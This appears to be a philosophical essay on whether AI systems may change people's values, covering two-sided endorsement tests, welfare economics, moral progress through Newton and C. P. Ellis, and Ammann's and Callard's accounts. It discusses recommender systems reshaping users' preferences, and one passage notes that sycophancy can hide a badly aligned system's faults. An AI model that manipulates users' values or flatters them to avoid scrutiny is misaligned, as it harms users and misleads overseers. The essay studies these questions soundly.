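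The biggest difference is that the people in this model can rate actions and their effects on the world, but not changes in their own values. In the last of the five examples, which Carroll and colleagues describe as rather implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD selects the policy of making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two.

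The man's calm self rates drinking two units at 0 and drinking one at −1, but has no way to express a preference against becoming anxious. The anxious self rates drinking two units at −5 and drinking one no higher, because it would be just as anxious either way. Both selves therefore accept the policy, although the man might well refuse the anxiety if asked about it, as he would be in a two-sided test of the value change.

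The model also cannot represent approval of a change. The casual runner who joins a club to care more about winning can rate races highly, but cannot do the same for becoming more competitive. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions rate transitions from one reward function to another. We could then write the two-sided test in their notation. A change from *θ* to *θ′* would pass if someone in state *θ* and someone in state *θ′* both approved of that transition.

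### Paralysis in welfare economics

Economists have run into similar trouble when judging what is good for people who choose inconsistently. Someone's choices may depend on the date, how a seller presents the options, or what they already own. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on the choices that stay consistent. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never choose the second when the first is available. This criterion never overrules people's choices, but Bernheim and Rangel admit it is "not universally discerning", since it leaves some options unranked.

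Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows how serious that gap can be. He treats an inconsistent person as a set of agents, one for each date or way of presenting the options, and counts a change as an improvement only if none of them objects. In one of his examples, people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman would pay at most £10 for another unit of clean air but would not give up a unit for less than £30. If a unit costs £20 to provide, she would not pay for more, and saving £20 would not compensate her for having less. The same is true at any cost between £10 and £30, so her preferences give a government no reason to change the amount.

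In a society of such people, almost any outcome may be impossible to improve on without someone objecting. Mandler proves that these outcomes can have the same dimension as the whole set of possible outcomes, so a small change from one usually leads to another. If a government has settled on one of them and minor pollution then appears, the standard typically requires no response.

This happens only when there is a range of prices at which the person would neither buy nor sell, like the gap between £10 and £30, so not every disagreement between a person's selves leads to it. But Mandler finds similar gaps in several common models, including one in which people give extra weight to the present at every date and therefore keep revising their plans. In *Interpersonal comparisons of utility and the policy paralysis problem*, Mandler (2000) had already discussed paralysis for cases where policymakers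 are uncertain about the people their policies will affect.

Too few policies pass for Bob, because natural Bob rejects everything except inaction. Mandler's economies have almost the opposite problem, since hardly any change satisfies everyone and too many outcomes therefore pass. Both problems result from treating disagreement between selves as a reason not to act, and both favour the status quo. In *The Trouble with Welfare Economics*, a chapter of his book, Mandler (2025) concludes that welfare economics then becomes useless as a practical guide.

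Instead of requiring a person's selves to agree, one could add up their utilities. Mandler finds in a conference paper that far fewer outcomes are optimal by this standard. But adding utilities requires a common scale for different selves, a difficulty that Pettigrew's averaging also faces.

Mandler (2025), in *Welfare and Policymaking*, suggests another approach that does not rely on preferences. A policy change passes his "availability test" if people can still afford whatever they bought before. They may not be better off, but he thinks nobody could legitimately object. The test suits taxes and prices better than changes in values. A recommender system could pass it by keeping Bob's old news feed one click away, even if the system also made sure he no longer wanted to read it.

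### Answers to the 2024 paper

The most direct reply comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences and want designers to govern how this happens. They describe ParetoUD as highly conservative and expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations. This seems right, but they are wrong that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD because it leaves preferences unchanged. Preferences can change without an AI system, and inaction is always unambiguously desirable only because the rule compares it with itself. Inaction fails ParetoUD if another policy is at least as good for every self and better for one.

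Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They track beliefs separately, and distinguish what an AI system does from how its designers present it. The system is meant to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change them. One limit, called inner coherence, restricts how much conflict the system may create between the layers. A chatbot would create such a conflict if it made someone crave its company while they still valued time with friends.

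This could detect some harm that overall ratings conceal, such as the pattern Gausen reported. But it would not detect a thorough conversion, because if the videos changed Bob's values as well as his viewing habits, his layers might agree with each other again.

Another limit, called reflective endorsement, considers only the final self, although it sounds closer to a two-sided test. It uses the person's final preferences to measure how dissatisfied they would be with what the system did, compared with readily available alternatives. Influenced Bob would not be dissatisfied at all, because the system showed him exactly what he now thinks it should have. Natural Bob would be equally satisfied if the system had left him alone. Both policies pass, just as nudges towards and away from parenthood both pass the "as judged by themselves" standard.

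To protect Bob, Kanwal and Tran would therefore have to rely on their other aims, such as keeping people's values grounded in accurate beliefs and limiting manipulation. These aims address what seems wrong with the videos more directly than Bob's later verdict does. But they offer their model as a sketch, and designers would still have to decide how much conflict or dissatisfaction to allow.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the same 2024 model and extends the worry about lock-in from one person to a whole society. Values shift between generations and when circumstances change abruptly, so a system that ties people strongly to their historical preferences will fit the world around them less and less. The paper also warns that sycophancy may hide a badly aligned system's faults, since users are less likely to notice a problem with a system that agrees with them.

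The 2024 paper assumes that we already know each self's preferences and how they change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines what to do when people's moral judgements shift over time and the reason is unclear. An AI system should probably follow the later answers if they reflect better-formed preferences, and ignore the change if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them.

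Telling a change in values from a passing error is especially important for a rule that gives every self a veto, and designers need some way to do this before they can apply the rule. Suppose someone approves of a policy on Monday, objects on Tuesday because they misread the question, and approves again on Wednesday. A system that treated each answer as coming from a separate self would have to reject the policy because of Tuesday's mistake. Collecting more answers would make this worse, because each one is another chance for a mistaken objection.

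## Would the test forbid deep moral progress?

When every possible self had a veto, an AI system could do nothing for Bob except leave him alone. That is reassuring if a person's existing values are decent, but a prior self with bad values has the same veto. Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, asks people to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. Many Romans owned slaves and enjoyed watching gladiators kill each other, and few would have agreed beforehand to become people who found these practices horrifying.

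Soares warns against permanently fixing a whole civilisation's values. A test for individuals would not do that, because the Romans' descendants did not need the Romans' permission to think differently. But the same worry arises within a single life, since a slave owner asked whether he would like to become someone who condemns slavery may well say no.

### The argument in steps

The objection concerns deep value changes, which alter the standards by which a person judges other values. It can be set out as follows.

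1. A deep value change replaces some of a person's standards.
2. The prior self judges the change by the standards that the change will replace.
3. Standards never favour their own replacement.
4. So the prior self never endorses a deep value change.
5. The two-sided test accepts a change only if the prior self endorses it.
6. So the test rejects every deep value change, including every deep moral improvement.

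The argument is valid, so its conclusions must be true if its premises are. Premises 1 and 5 only repeat the definitions of a deep value change and a two-sided test, so any mistake must be in premise 2 or 3.

Both claims are doubtful. People hold many standards, and a change that replaces some leaves others in place, so the prior self can also judge the change by the standards that will survive it. A standard can also count against itself. For example, a man who believes whatever his newspaper prints may read in it that it has been lying to him for years, which gives him a reason, by his own standard, to stop trusting it.

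If either premise is false, the argument does not show that the test rejects every deep moral improvement. The test might still reject many of the improvements that mattered most. To judge whether it does, we need to look at real people.

### John Newton

John Newton (1725–1807) commanded slave ships, became a clergyman, wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace" and in old age campaigned against the slave trade. He worked in the trade for years after his religious conversion. In the mid-1740s he was a blasphemous sailor, as he confessed in *An Authentic Narrative* in 1764. He converted during a storm at sea in March 1748. Two years later he took command of a slave ship. He made three voyages as captain and was about to sail on a fourth in 1754 when a sudden illness made him resign. His pamphlet against the trade appeared in January 1788, almost forty years after his conversion.

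So Newton's values changed at least twice. As a young blasphemer, he would hardly have approved in advance of becoming devout, though he was grateful for it ever afterwards, and this change presumably fails the two-sided test. For years his conversion did nothing to turn him against the slave trade. *Two Curates, Two Baptists, and a Poet*, an article on abolitionists in the town of Olney, quotes his remark in 1793, apparently about his religious devotion, that his heart had perhaps never been "more warm and fixed" than on his last two voyages.

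Newton's change from captain to abolitionist matters more here. If someone had asked him in 1754 whether he approved of becoming a man who thought his trade criminal, he would probably have answered that the trade was lawful and that he did not want to be talked into an error. In his 1788 pamphlet *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, he recalled that the work was disagreeable but that he "never had a scruple upon this head at the time" and no friend suggested one. He believed that Providence had allotted him this line of work, and that his conscience required only that he treat the slaves as humanely as his own safety allowed.

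Yet he also thought he would have left sooner if he had considered the trade wrong. If asked whether he wanted to give up whatever he was doing wrong, he would surely have said yes. Almost anyone would, so this general approval is worth little. The group that recruited the lonely student could have obtained it from her too, by offering to free her from her mistakes. Asking him about the specific change would be more informative, and he would probably have said no.

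Pettigrew's test asks what Newton would have said with all the relevant evidence, but this may not change the answer. Newton already had plenty of evidence. He had seen men shackled together for months, flogged until they no longer had the strength to groan, and tortured with thumbscrews. In a passage quoted in Rouse's *John Newton (1725–1807)*, he explained that "custom, example, and interest, had blinded my eyes". An idealised captain who paid full attention to his captives' suffering and ignored his own income would probably have condemned the trade. But these requirements are as much moral as intellectual, and another slave trader could object that they settle the answer in advance.

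There was also no obvious moment at which to ask Newton for his approval. In 1764, ten years after leaving the sea, he still wrote of the slave trade that he had never had "the least scruple as to its lawfulness", in a letter that Bible Teaching Program reproduces, although the chains and shackles had sometimes shocked him. According to Rouse, none of the book's many readers criticised him for it, though Rouse thinks he was by then becoming aware of the trade's inhumanity. Over the following years he knew Moravian missionaries who worked among slaves in the West Indies, read letters from the African-American poet Phillis Wheatley, and welcomed a former slave, James Albert Ukawsaw Gronniosaw, to Olney. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, he drifted into his later views. He might have approved of those views more readily as a clergyman in 1764 than as a captain in 1754, so the test's result depends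 partly on which earlier Newton we consult.

His changed self clearly approved of the change. In the pamphlet, he publicly confesses to helping cause misery and admits that his confession "comes too late to prevent, or repair" it.

### C. P. Ellis

It is uncertain whether Newton would have approved of his change beforehand, but C. P. Ellis would almost certainly have rejected his. Ellis led the Ku Klux Klan in Durham, North Carolina, and fought the desegregation of the city's schools. In 1971 he agreed to co-chair ten days of public meetings about the schools with Ann Atwater, a Black civil rights organiser whom he hated. At the end he tore up his Klan membership card in front of the audience. He later became an official of a mostly Black union, and he and Atwater remained friends until he died in 2005.

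In 1970 he would have been insulted if anyone had asked whether he would approve of becoming an integrationist. Everything he then believed about race implied that the change would make him a worse man, and he would lose the friends who had made him feel important. He did lose most of them, and was still glad that he had changed. The two-sided test rejects the change because his earlier self would not have approved of it, though it is hard to think of a clearer improvement.

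The account Ellis gave the oral historian Studs Terkel, published in 1980, suggests that the refusal was less firm than it sounds. City councillors used to phone him at night to ask for the Klan's support. When he met one of them downtown and expected a handshake, the man crossed the street to avoid him, and Ellis began to suspect that the councillors were using him. Then, during the meetings, he learned that Atwater's children were having much the same trouble at school as his own. He already resented powerful people who looked down on the poor, and he wanted schools to treat his children decently. These values survived the change and helped bring it about.

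### Values that already condemn the practice

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks most moral progress resembles this part of Ellis's story. In her 1999 article *The Idea of Moral Progress*, she argues that people improve morally by more fully understanding ideas they already have, such as justice, and then seeing that their practices fall short. They rarely need a fundamentally new moral idea. If she is right, the prior self can judge a change by deeper standards that support it, rather than by the standards the change will replace.

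The title page of Newton's pamphlet carries the Golden Rule from the Gospel of Matthew. Newton would have accepted this rule when he captained slave ships, and to condemn the trade he only had to apply it to people he had left out. He similarly applies the language of politics to the captives, calling the leaders of slave revolts "patriots" and the captive who betrays them a traitor to the cause of liberty.

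Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), a book on moral progress, describes the reasoning behind such extensions. Suppose people grant moral status to members of their own group because those members can feel, reason and direct their own lives. If outsiders turn out to have the same capacities to the same degree, it becomes hard to keep denying them the same status. The conclusion may be new, but it follows from a standard the group already uses.

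Moody-Adams also argues that people can hold such standards for years without acting on them because they are often guilty of what she calls affected ignorance, choosing not to know what they could and should know. Newton comes close to confessing this in his remark about custom and interest. On her view, we would learn little from the captain's refusal about what his values implied, because he had avoided working that out.

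This is a good answer to the claim that the test forbids all deep moral progress, but it is weaker evidence that the prior self would actually approve. Newton accepted the Golden Rule for at least sixteen years without any moral doubts about the slave trade. Seneca, the Roman philosopher, told a friend to treat his slaves as he would want a superior to treat him, but did not conclude that Romans should free their slaves. A person with several standards has to decide which takes priority. As a captain, Newton thought that Providence had given him his job, and he could believe that he was obeying all of his standards at once.

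A defender of the test might count the person's deeper value as approval of the change, whatever the person says. The captain would then have endorsed his future abolitionism without knowing it. But the test would be using our interpretation of him instead of his own answer.

### Standards that expose their own failure

Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor deny the other doubtful premise. They think a person's current standards can support giving up those same standards.

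In a 1977 essay, MacIntyre describes what he calls an epistemological crisis, in which events stop making sense by the standards a person has relied on. For example, a man who believes that his employers value him highly is suddenly fired. He has to work out why it happened and why he failed to see it coming. MacIntyre holds that a new outlook is rationally superior if it solves the problem that the old outlook could not solve and explains why the old outlook failed. The man can recognise this success without first adopting the new outlook, because he already knew, by his old standards, that something had gone wrong.

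Ellis's encounter in the street fits this description well. He had thought the town's white leaders respected him. He came to think they stayed in control by keeping poor white and poor Black people fighting each other. This view explained both the snub and why he had been slow to notice, since the Klan had given him somebody else to blame.

Taylor argues that we don't need a neutral standard to compare two outlooks, because we can assess the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if it reduces error, perhaps by clearing up a confusion or taking account of something the person had been ignoring. In one of his examples, Joe can't tell whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that love and resentment are incompatible. When he realises that they are compatible, he understands his own feelings better. He doesn't need a theory of love to know that this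 is progress, and he could return to his earlier view only by becoming confused again.

Newton's explanation of his past has the same form: he says that inattention and self-interest had kept people from perceiving an evil that was there all along. But he gave this explanation only after he had changed. When he was a captain, he was not in a crisis, and his outlook was not visibly breaking down. An account of how a change reduced error makes the changed self's approval more credible, because other people can check the account. But it cannot win the prior self's approval unless that self already senses that something is wrong.

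People can also produce such accounts too easily. The student who took vows of obedience might say that pride used to blind her to the group's wisdom. A defender of the slave trade might have said that Newton was following custom and example in 1788, when respectable people were campaigning for abolition, just as he had in 1754, when hardly anyone was. Newton's account is better, because the suffering he says he overlooked was real and he had a financial motive for overlooking it. But anyone who accepts it on these grounds already thinks that the suffering of slaves matters, which was the point in dispute.

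### The veto also blocks decline

Even these replies may not account for some improvements. Sauer discusses a kind of moral conversion, described by the philosopher John McDowell, that makes sense but that nobody could have reached by reasoning from their earlier motives. Faulkner's young Crow warrior was in a similar position. Sauer adds that such conversions are often unwelcome, since a fraudster, for example, would usually prefer to remain one and keep the money.

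People convert to worse values as well as better ones. Sauer, drawing on the philosopher Bruce Waller, uses this fact against the argument that conversions are evidence of objective moral truths, since such truths would not explain why some people convert in the wrong direction. The same fact is a problem for anyone who wants to ignore the prior self's refusal of a conversion. A conversion to cruelty can feel as compelling as a conversion to kindness, so we cannot use that feeling to decide which refusals to ignore.

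The slave trade itself caused moral decline. Newton knew of no way of making money, not even highway robbery, that tended more directly "to efface the moral sense". He repeats a report, which he could not authenticate but had no reason to doubt, of a ship's mate who threw a crying baby into the sea because it kept him awake. Newton thought that such men had once been as kind as anyone else. A boy signing on for his first voyage would presumably have been horrified to think of becoming that mate. The two-sided test would then reject the change, even if the mate later felt comfortable with himself.

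People who give this reply dispute none of the premises. They accept that the test blocks some deep improvements but argue that its protection is worth that loss. Whether they are right depends on the values people start with. Suppose, with invented figures, that powerful people want to make 100 deep changes to others' values that the prior selves would refuse. In a fairly decent society, 80 of these might be for the worse and 20 for the better, so the veto would block four times as many bad changes as good ones. Among slave traders, the numbers might be reversed. People in a society with terrible values are also badly placed to recognize that its values are terrible.

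There is still some reason to worry more about moral decline than about missed progress. After a deep change, the changed self becomes the prior self for the next one, and someone converted to cruelty will veto changing back. A person who refuses an improvement can change their mind later, as Newton eventually did. So when only the person's own life is at stake, it seems sensible to wait.

Delay seems much less sensible when other people suffer for it. Newton writes of ships carrying 150 or 200 enslaved men and says that about two-thirds of the captives were usually male, which implies 225 to 300 captives in all. He made three voyages as captain after becoming a Christian.

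### Deciding which self is the real one

So far, our judgments about the cases have relied on our own moral views. We discount Ellis's refusal to leave the Klan and respect the boy's refusal to become brutal because we think racism and brutality are wrong. People often express this by saying that deep down Ellis was always better than the Klan. Experiments suggest that such claims are usually not discoveries about the person. If they were, we could use them to decide between the two selves without taking a moral position.

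Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how people decide which behaviour reflects someone's "true self". In one study, 130 participants imagined a person who differed from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed. Some changes were for the better, some for the worse, and some morally neutral, such as a switch between Macs and PCs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self (their deepest, most essential part), a surface self learned from society, or neither. They were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the true self.

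Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four good changes and four bad ones, and on average traced 2.72 of the good changes to the true self but only 2.14 of the bad ones. The gap was similar in the item closest to Ellis's case, which concerned ethnic minorities. About 66 per cent of those who read the good version traced the change to the true self, compared with 56 per cent of those who read the bad version. The tendency has exceptions, such as the item about a boss, where participants traced the bad change to the true self more often than the good one.

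Another study by Newman and colleagues, with 201 participants, examined whether the observer's own morals affected the answer. Lee and Feldman repeated this study too. The researchers classed four changes as liberal, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and four as conservative, such as from atheist to religious. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to change. The averages were as follows.

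| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each side was more inclined to see the true self in changes it agreed with. This political difference was much larger in the replication than in the original study, with a partial eta-squared (a standard measure of effect size) of 0.35 compared with 0.04. The difference between good, bad and neutral changes was smaller, at 0.20 compared with 0.39.

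Real disputes can follow the same pattern. The Uehiro Centre's *What is my "true self"?* discusses Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure" and constantly fought his own attraction to men. Many people would have advised him to be true to himself, meaning that he should accept being gay, but a conservative Christian could give the same advice and mean that he should keep fighting. Christy (2016) mentions related work in which participants were more likely to attribute egalitarian impulses to a person's true self than racist ones.

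These experiments suggest that when observers say which self is the real one, they are partly reporting their own values. A panel of segregationists in 1971, for example, might have concluded that the meetings had corrupted the real C. P. Ellis. None of the experiments tested whether a prior self should have a veto, and they do not show that anyone is wrong to side with the egalitarian.

They also give us a reason to be careful with Moody-Adams's reply, since we may be too ready to believe that a slave trader's deeper values agreed with ours. What Newton wrote in 1764 is especially useful evidence because he wrote it before he publicly turned against the trade. It shows some discomfort but doesn't suggest that he was secretly an abolitionist.

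### The people whom the test does not ask

The most damaging objection is that the test requires approval from the wrong person. Whether Newton's values should have changed mattered far more to the people chained below his deck than to Newton, yet the test does not require their approval. They clearly wanted their freedom, since Newton says that slave revolts were "always meditated" and that crews took it for granted that the captives would try to free themselves. It would be absurd to tell these people that their captain's conversion was unacceptable because he preferred his present outlook.

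In debates about paternalism and nudging, it makes sense to give people authority over their own lives, but even Mill did not extend that authority to conduct that harms others. Someone who would rather not become a parent is deciding largely about their own life, but a slaveholder who would rather not respect slaves is also deciding about the slaves' lives.

If we relied on the two-sided test, we would even object to the slave trade for the wrong reason. Newton's pamphlet begins with the harm to British crews. He estimated that at least a fifth of the people who sailed from England on slave ships never came back, and he thought the trade brutalised many of those who did. The young sailors would have refused to become brutal, so this change fails the test and counts against the trade. But the test doesn't capture the main wrong done to the captives, because that wrong was not a change in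 their values.

Polling everyone whom a value change affects would not be enough to repair the test. Ellis's change also affected his friends in the Klan, who were furious. To ignore their objections and listen to Atwater, we would need a moral theory of whose interests are legitimate, and the verdict would then depend mostly on that theory.

### A limit on what may be done to a mind

A better answer is that the test only limits what may be done to a person's mind and doesn't define moral progress. On this reading, Ellis's new values can be better than his old ones even if the test forbids anyone to give them to him with a drug. Newton's change of heart doesn't violate the test, because nobody imposed it on him.

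On this reading, the slaveholder's refusal can block a change to his beliefs, but it cannot keep his slaves in captivity. When Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, it changed what captains were allowed to do. It did not change any captain's mind or ask whether he wished to become an abolitionist. On Sauer's theory, this would be the normal case, because moral progress happens mainly in institutions and not in individual minds. If so, a rule that protects individual minds prevents less progress than the objection assumes.

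The separation is not complete, because laws depend on people who have changed their minds. Before the parliamentary debates began, the Abolition Committee sent Newton's pamphlet to every member of both Houses. Some of these men had probably never approved of becoming abolitionists, and some would have said beforehand that they did not want to. If the test ruled out sending them the pamphlet, it would forbid ordinary moral argument. So this answer works only if the test applies to only some ways of changing people, and its defenders have to explain why a drug needs prior approval and a pamphlet does not. The invitation to Ellis should also be permitted, because he agreed to attend some meetings about schools and nobody needed his permission to let him hear Atwater's views.

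Even where the test does apply, a refusal cannot always be decisive. Newton describes the captain of a slave ship on the African coast as having absolute command; hardly anything could happen on board without his permission or connivance. Suppose the ship's surgeon could secretly give such a captain a harmless drug that made him care about his captives as much as he cared about his own children, and that the captain would have refused it. If the surgeon could free the captives or lock the captain in his cabin, the surgeon should do that instead, because it would stop the cruelty and leave the captain free to think what he liked. But if the drug were the only way to protect several hundred people, it is very hard to believe that the captain's attachment to his old values should stop the surgeon from using it.

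## Should both selves judge the process instead of the result?

C. P. Ellis would have refused to become an integrationist, but he agreed to spend ten days at public meetings about schools. His change fails a two-sided test if both selves judge the result, but it probably passes if they judge how the change came about, because he chose to attend and was later glad he had.

A prior self can approve of a way of changing, such as hearing an argument, studying a subject or living abroad, without approving of the values that result. The two selves then don't have to agree on those values. Similarly, people who voted for the losing candidate in an election usually accept the result because they accept the procedure. Judging the process can also be stricter than judging the result, as it was for the piano pupil who hated the teacher's methods.

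### Three jazz lovers

Nora Ammann calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. She focuses on procedure because the result may be good by the new values and bad by the old ones, or the reverse.

Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel (whom she also calls David) goes to a jazz concert with a friend and secretly sleeps through parts of it. But he has an inkling that he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he appreciates jazz as deeply as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender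 system starts showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

All three end up with the same love of jazz, so the result cannot explain why Elsa's change seems wrong and Daniel's does not. Ammann explains the difference by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology and undermined her control.

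Ammann concludes that Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, but they did not seek the music out, the system probably served its owner's profits more than their curiosity, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. She offers her criterion as a starting point and wants to test it on cases from parenting and education.

The comparison does not control for whether each person wanted the change beforehand. Daniel already hoped to appreciate jazz when he began, and the other two did not, so we may approve of his change partly because he wanted it and not only because he controlled it. If Elsa had longed to love jazz, read an accurate description of the cult's methods, and joined in order to undergo them, her change would seem less objectionable, even though she would be no more able to stop it once inside.

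Ammann's criterion requires that people can intervene, not that they approve, so it is not itself an endorsement test. Finley could have closed the app but may never have thought about whether to. A two-sided test of process would add a judgement from each self, and these might come out as follows.

| Person | Power to stop or redirect | Prior self's view of the process | Changed self's view of the process |
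|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Strong | Approves | Approves |
| Elsa | Weak | Would presumably refuse | May approve, if the cult teaches members to admire its methods |
| Finley | Somewhat weakened | Has probably never considered it | Probably does not mind |

The criterion helps explain why a drug seems to need prior approval but a pamphlet does not. Someone reading a pamphlet can put it down, look for mistakes or ask a person who disagrees. A slave-ship captain whose surgeon secretly drugs him cannot do any of these things.

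One of Ammann's readers considered a simpler rule, that anything that directly alters a person's brain is illegitimate. Antidepressants are an exception. They act on the brain and may change what a depressed person cares about, but there is usually nothing wrong with taking them. Ammann's criterion can allow for this, because patients normally choose the drug and can stop taking it. The reader then imagined someone who chooses an antidepressant and unexpectedly develops schizophrenia. This patient directed the process at the start but could not redirect what followed.

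### A bridge and a button

Another reader suggested that a value change could be acceptable without being legitimate. Similarly, people may be right to cross a hanging bridge even though they cannot change course halfway without risking injury. The reader proposed accepting such a change if the person's current self and a better-informed, idealised future self would both endorse it. This is a two-sided test with an idealised self in place of the changed one.

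Ammann saw the appeal, because people sometimes benefit from being able to commit to something for a while. But she doubted that each person has a single, coherent idealised self, and asked how anyone could apply the rule without knowing what that self would accept.

Ammann's doubts seem reasonable, but the bridge is still a problem for her own criterion. People who freely choose to have a child direct the process at the beginning but have little power to reverse it later. If legitimacy requires both kinds of control, ordinary parenthood looks suspect. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, which reduces the problem, but then someone has to decide how much control is enough.

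Ammann also grants that her criterion would forbid some good changes. Suppose pressing a button would magically make everyone in the world peaceful. Her criterion rules this out, unless the button works through a process that is legitimate for everyone it affects. She would keep the criterion anyway, because she fears giving it up would risk "much worse fates".

This rule is persuasive for AI systems that millions of people use. A developer who is allowed to press the button for peace could also press it for another cause that seems just as good to them. The rule is harder to accept in a single emergency, for the same reason as in the captain's case. If nobody presses the button, people will die in the next war so that everyone else can stay free to keep their values.

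A 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, applies the same idea to AI, arguing that AI systems should neither cause value changes illegitimately nor prevent legitimate ones. A music service would prevent a legitimate change if it noticed Daniel's boredom at the concert and never offered him jazz again.

### Reaching for a value before grasping it

Daniel's inkling comes from Agnes Callard's theory of aspiration, the process of working to acquire values one does not yet fully hold. Aspirants act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. Part of such a reason appeals to them as they are now, and they will fully see the rest only once they have changed.

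One of her examples is a woman who wants to love classical music. She tries to please her music teacher, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot skip it for a film, and pinches herself to stay awake during the performance. People who love music don't need to pinch themselves, so her behaviour makes sense as a response to the music only because she is working towards listening without effort.

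Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that endorsement cannot explain how people acquire values, such as a love of music, because they can endorse only what they already value. Suppose a man values only family, honesty and comfort. If he asks himself whether comfort is valuable, he will tend to say yes, because he is judging partly by how much he values it. He could ask whether someone who valued only family and honesty should also value comfort, but the answer would not tell him what to do, because he is not that person. Or he could check whether his values fit together and conclude that he ought to care about politics too, but he could conclude this without coming to care about politics.

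This is a good argument against the idea that approval creates values, but a two-sided test does not depend on that idea. It requires only a judgement that the change would be acceptable, and the man who thinks he ought to care about politics can make that judgement before he cares.

Callard also adapts a more threatening dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If someone's new values follow from their old ones, they have only worked out the consequences of what they already valued. If the new values do not follow, the change happened by accident or through outside influence, and the person did not bring it about. A prior self would then have grounds to approve only changes that are not really new.

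Callard replies that the dilemma overlooks people who partly appreciate a value and are trying to appreciate it more. In her view, the later self sets the standard; the woman at the symphony, for example, measures her efforts against the music lover she hopes to become. Aspirants "don't pre-approve" of that later self, she writes, but hope it will approve of them.

Callard denies that aspirants approve the result in advance, but her account leaves room for them to approve the process. An aspirant can decide that music classes are worth taking while admitting that she does not yet know what she will gain from them. Callard compares people to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea. The crew have to do the work themselves, but they need not keep the original design and could turn a rowing boat into a warship.

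However, aspirants rely heavily on teachers and mentors to tell them whether they are making progress, which makes them easy to mislead. Unlike a patient who already knows that she wants to be cured, an aspirant cannot be sure that she wants the new value until she has it. The lonely student whose group taught her to value obedience could fit Callard's description closely. She might sense that obedience offers something she lacks, work hard at it, look up to the member she hopes to become, and let the group's leaders judge her progress.

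Callard describes aspiration as learning, so she could answer that the student learns nothing if obedience should not come above everything else. That may be true, but it is a judgement about the student's new values, and we turned to the process because the two selves could not agree about those values.

### Judging gains in wisdom

People who disagree about values may still agree about which changes are improvements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested this with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should respond to one of three users: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old son refused to do his homework, or someone who wanted a description of the weapons that rioters used on January 6th.

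A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own lives. It then summarised each person's value as a short list of things to pay attention to, leaving out anything that mattered only as a means to something else.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one there. This may be because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one, as in Charles Taylor's account of transitions, or because it balances the old value against other concerns.

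For the homework question, participants thought that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed the better way to reach it. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment would only be a "shift in focus", because it replaces one basic good with another.

The result was a "moral graph", a map of 85 values with 100 links between them, where a link means that most of those asked thought one value wiser than the other. The links formed only one small loop. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented. When shown their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent agreed that their value's position was fair.

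This last figure is the most relevant to a two-sided test, because someone who sees that others prefer a different value resembles a prior self looking ahead to values it does not hold. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same result as participants endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. But the question was whether their value's position was fair, and a person can accept a ranking as fair without giving up their value, just as a voter can accept losing an election. The figure is therefore better evidence that participants approved of the process than that they approved of its result.

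The study also suggests that people can see merit in values that come from experiences they have not had. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". This value rose to the top of the ranking as the researchers included more participants' judgements. The result is encouraging for prior selves, who have to judge a life they have not lived, but it covers only one value.

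The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good writer could probably do the same for the reverse transition. For example, a mother who used to encourage curiosity might notice that her son gives up whenever a subject gets difficult, and realise that curiosity needs discipline to survive. If GPT-4 mostly wrote stories in one direction, the near-absence of cycles may reflect its bias more than the participants' opinions. Showing different people equally persuasive stories in both directions would help settle this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and say researchers need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

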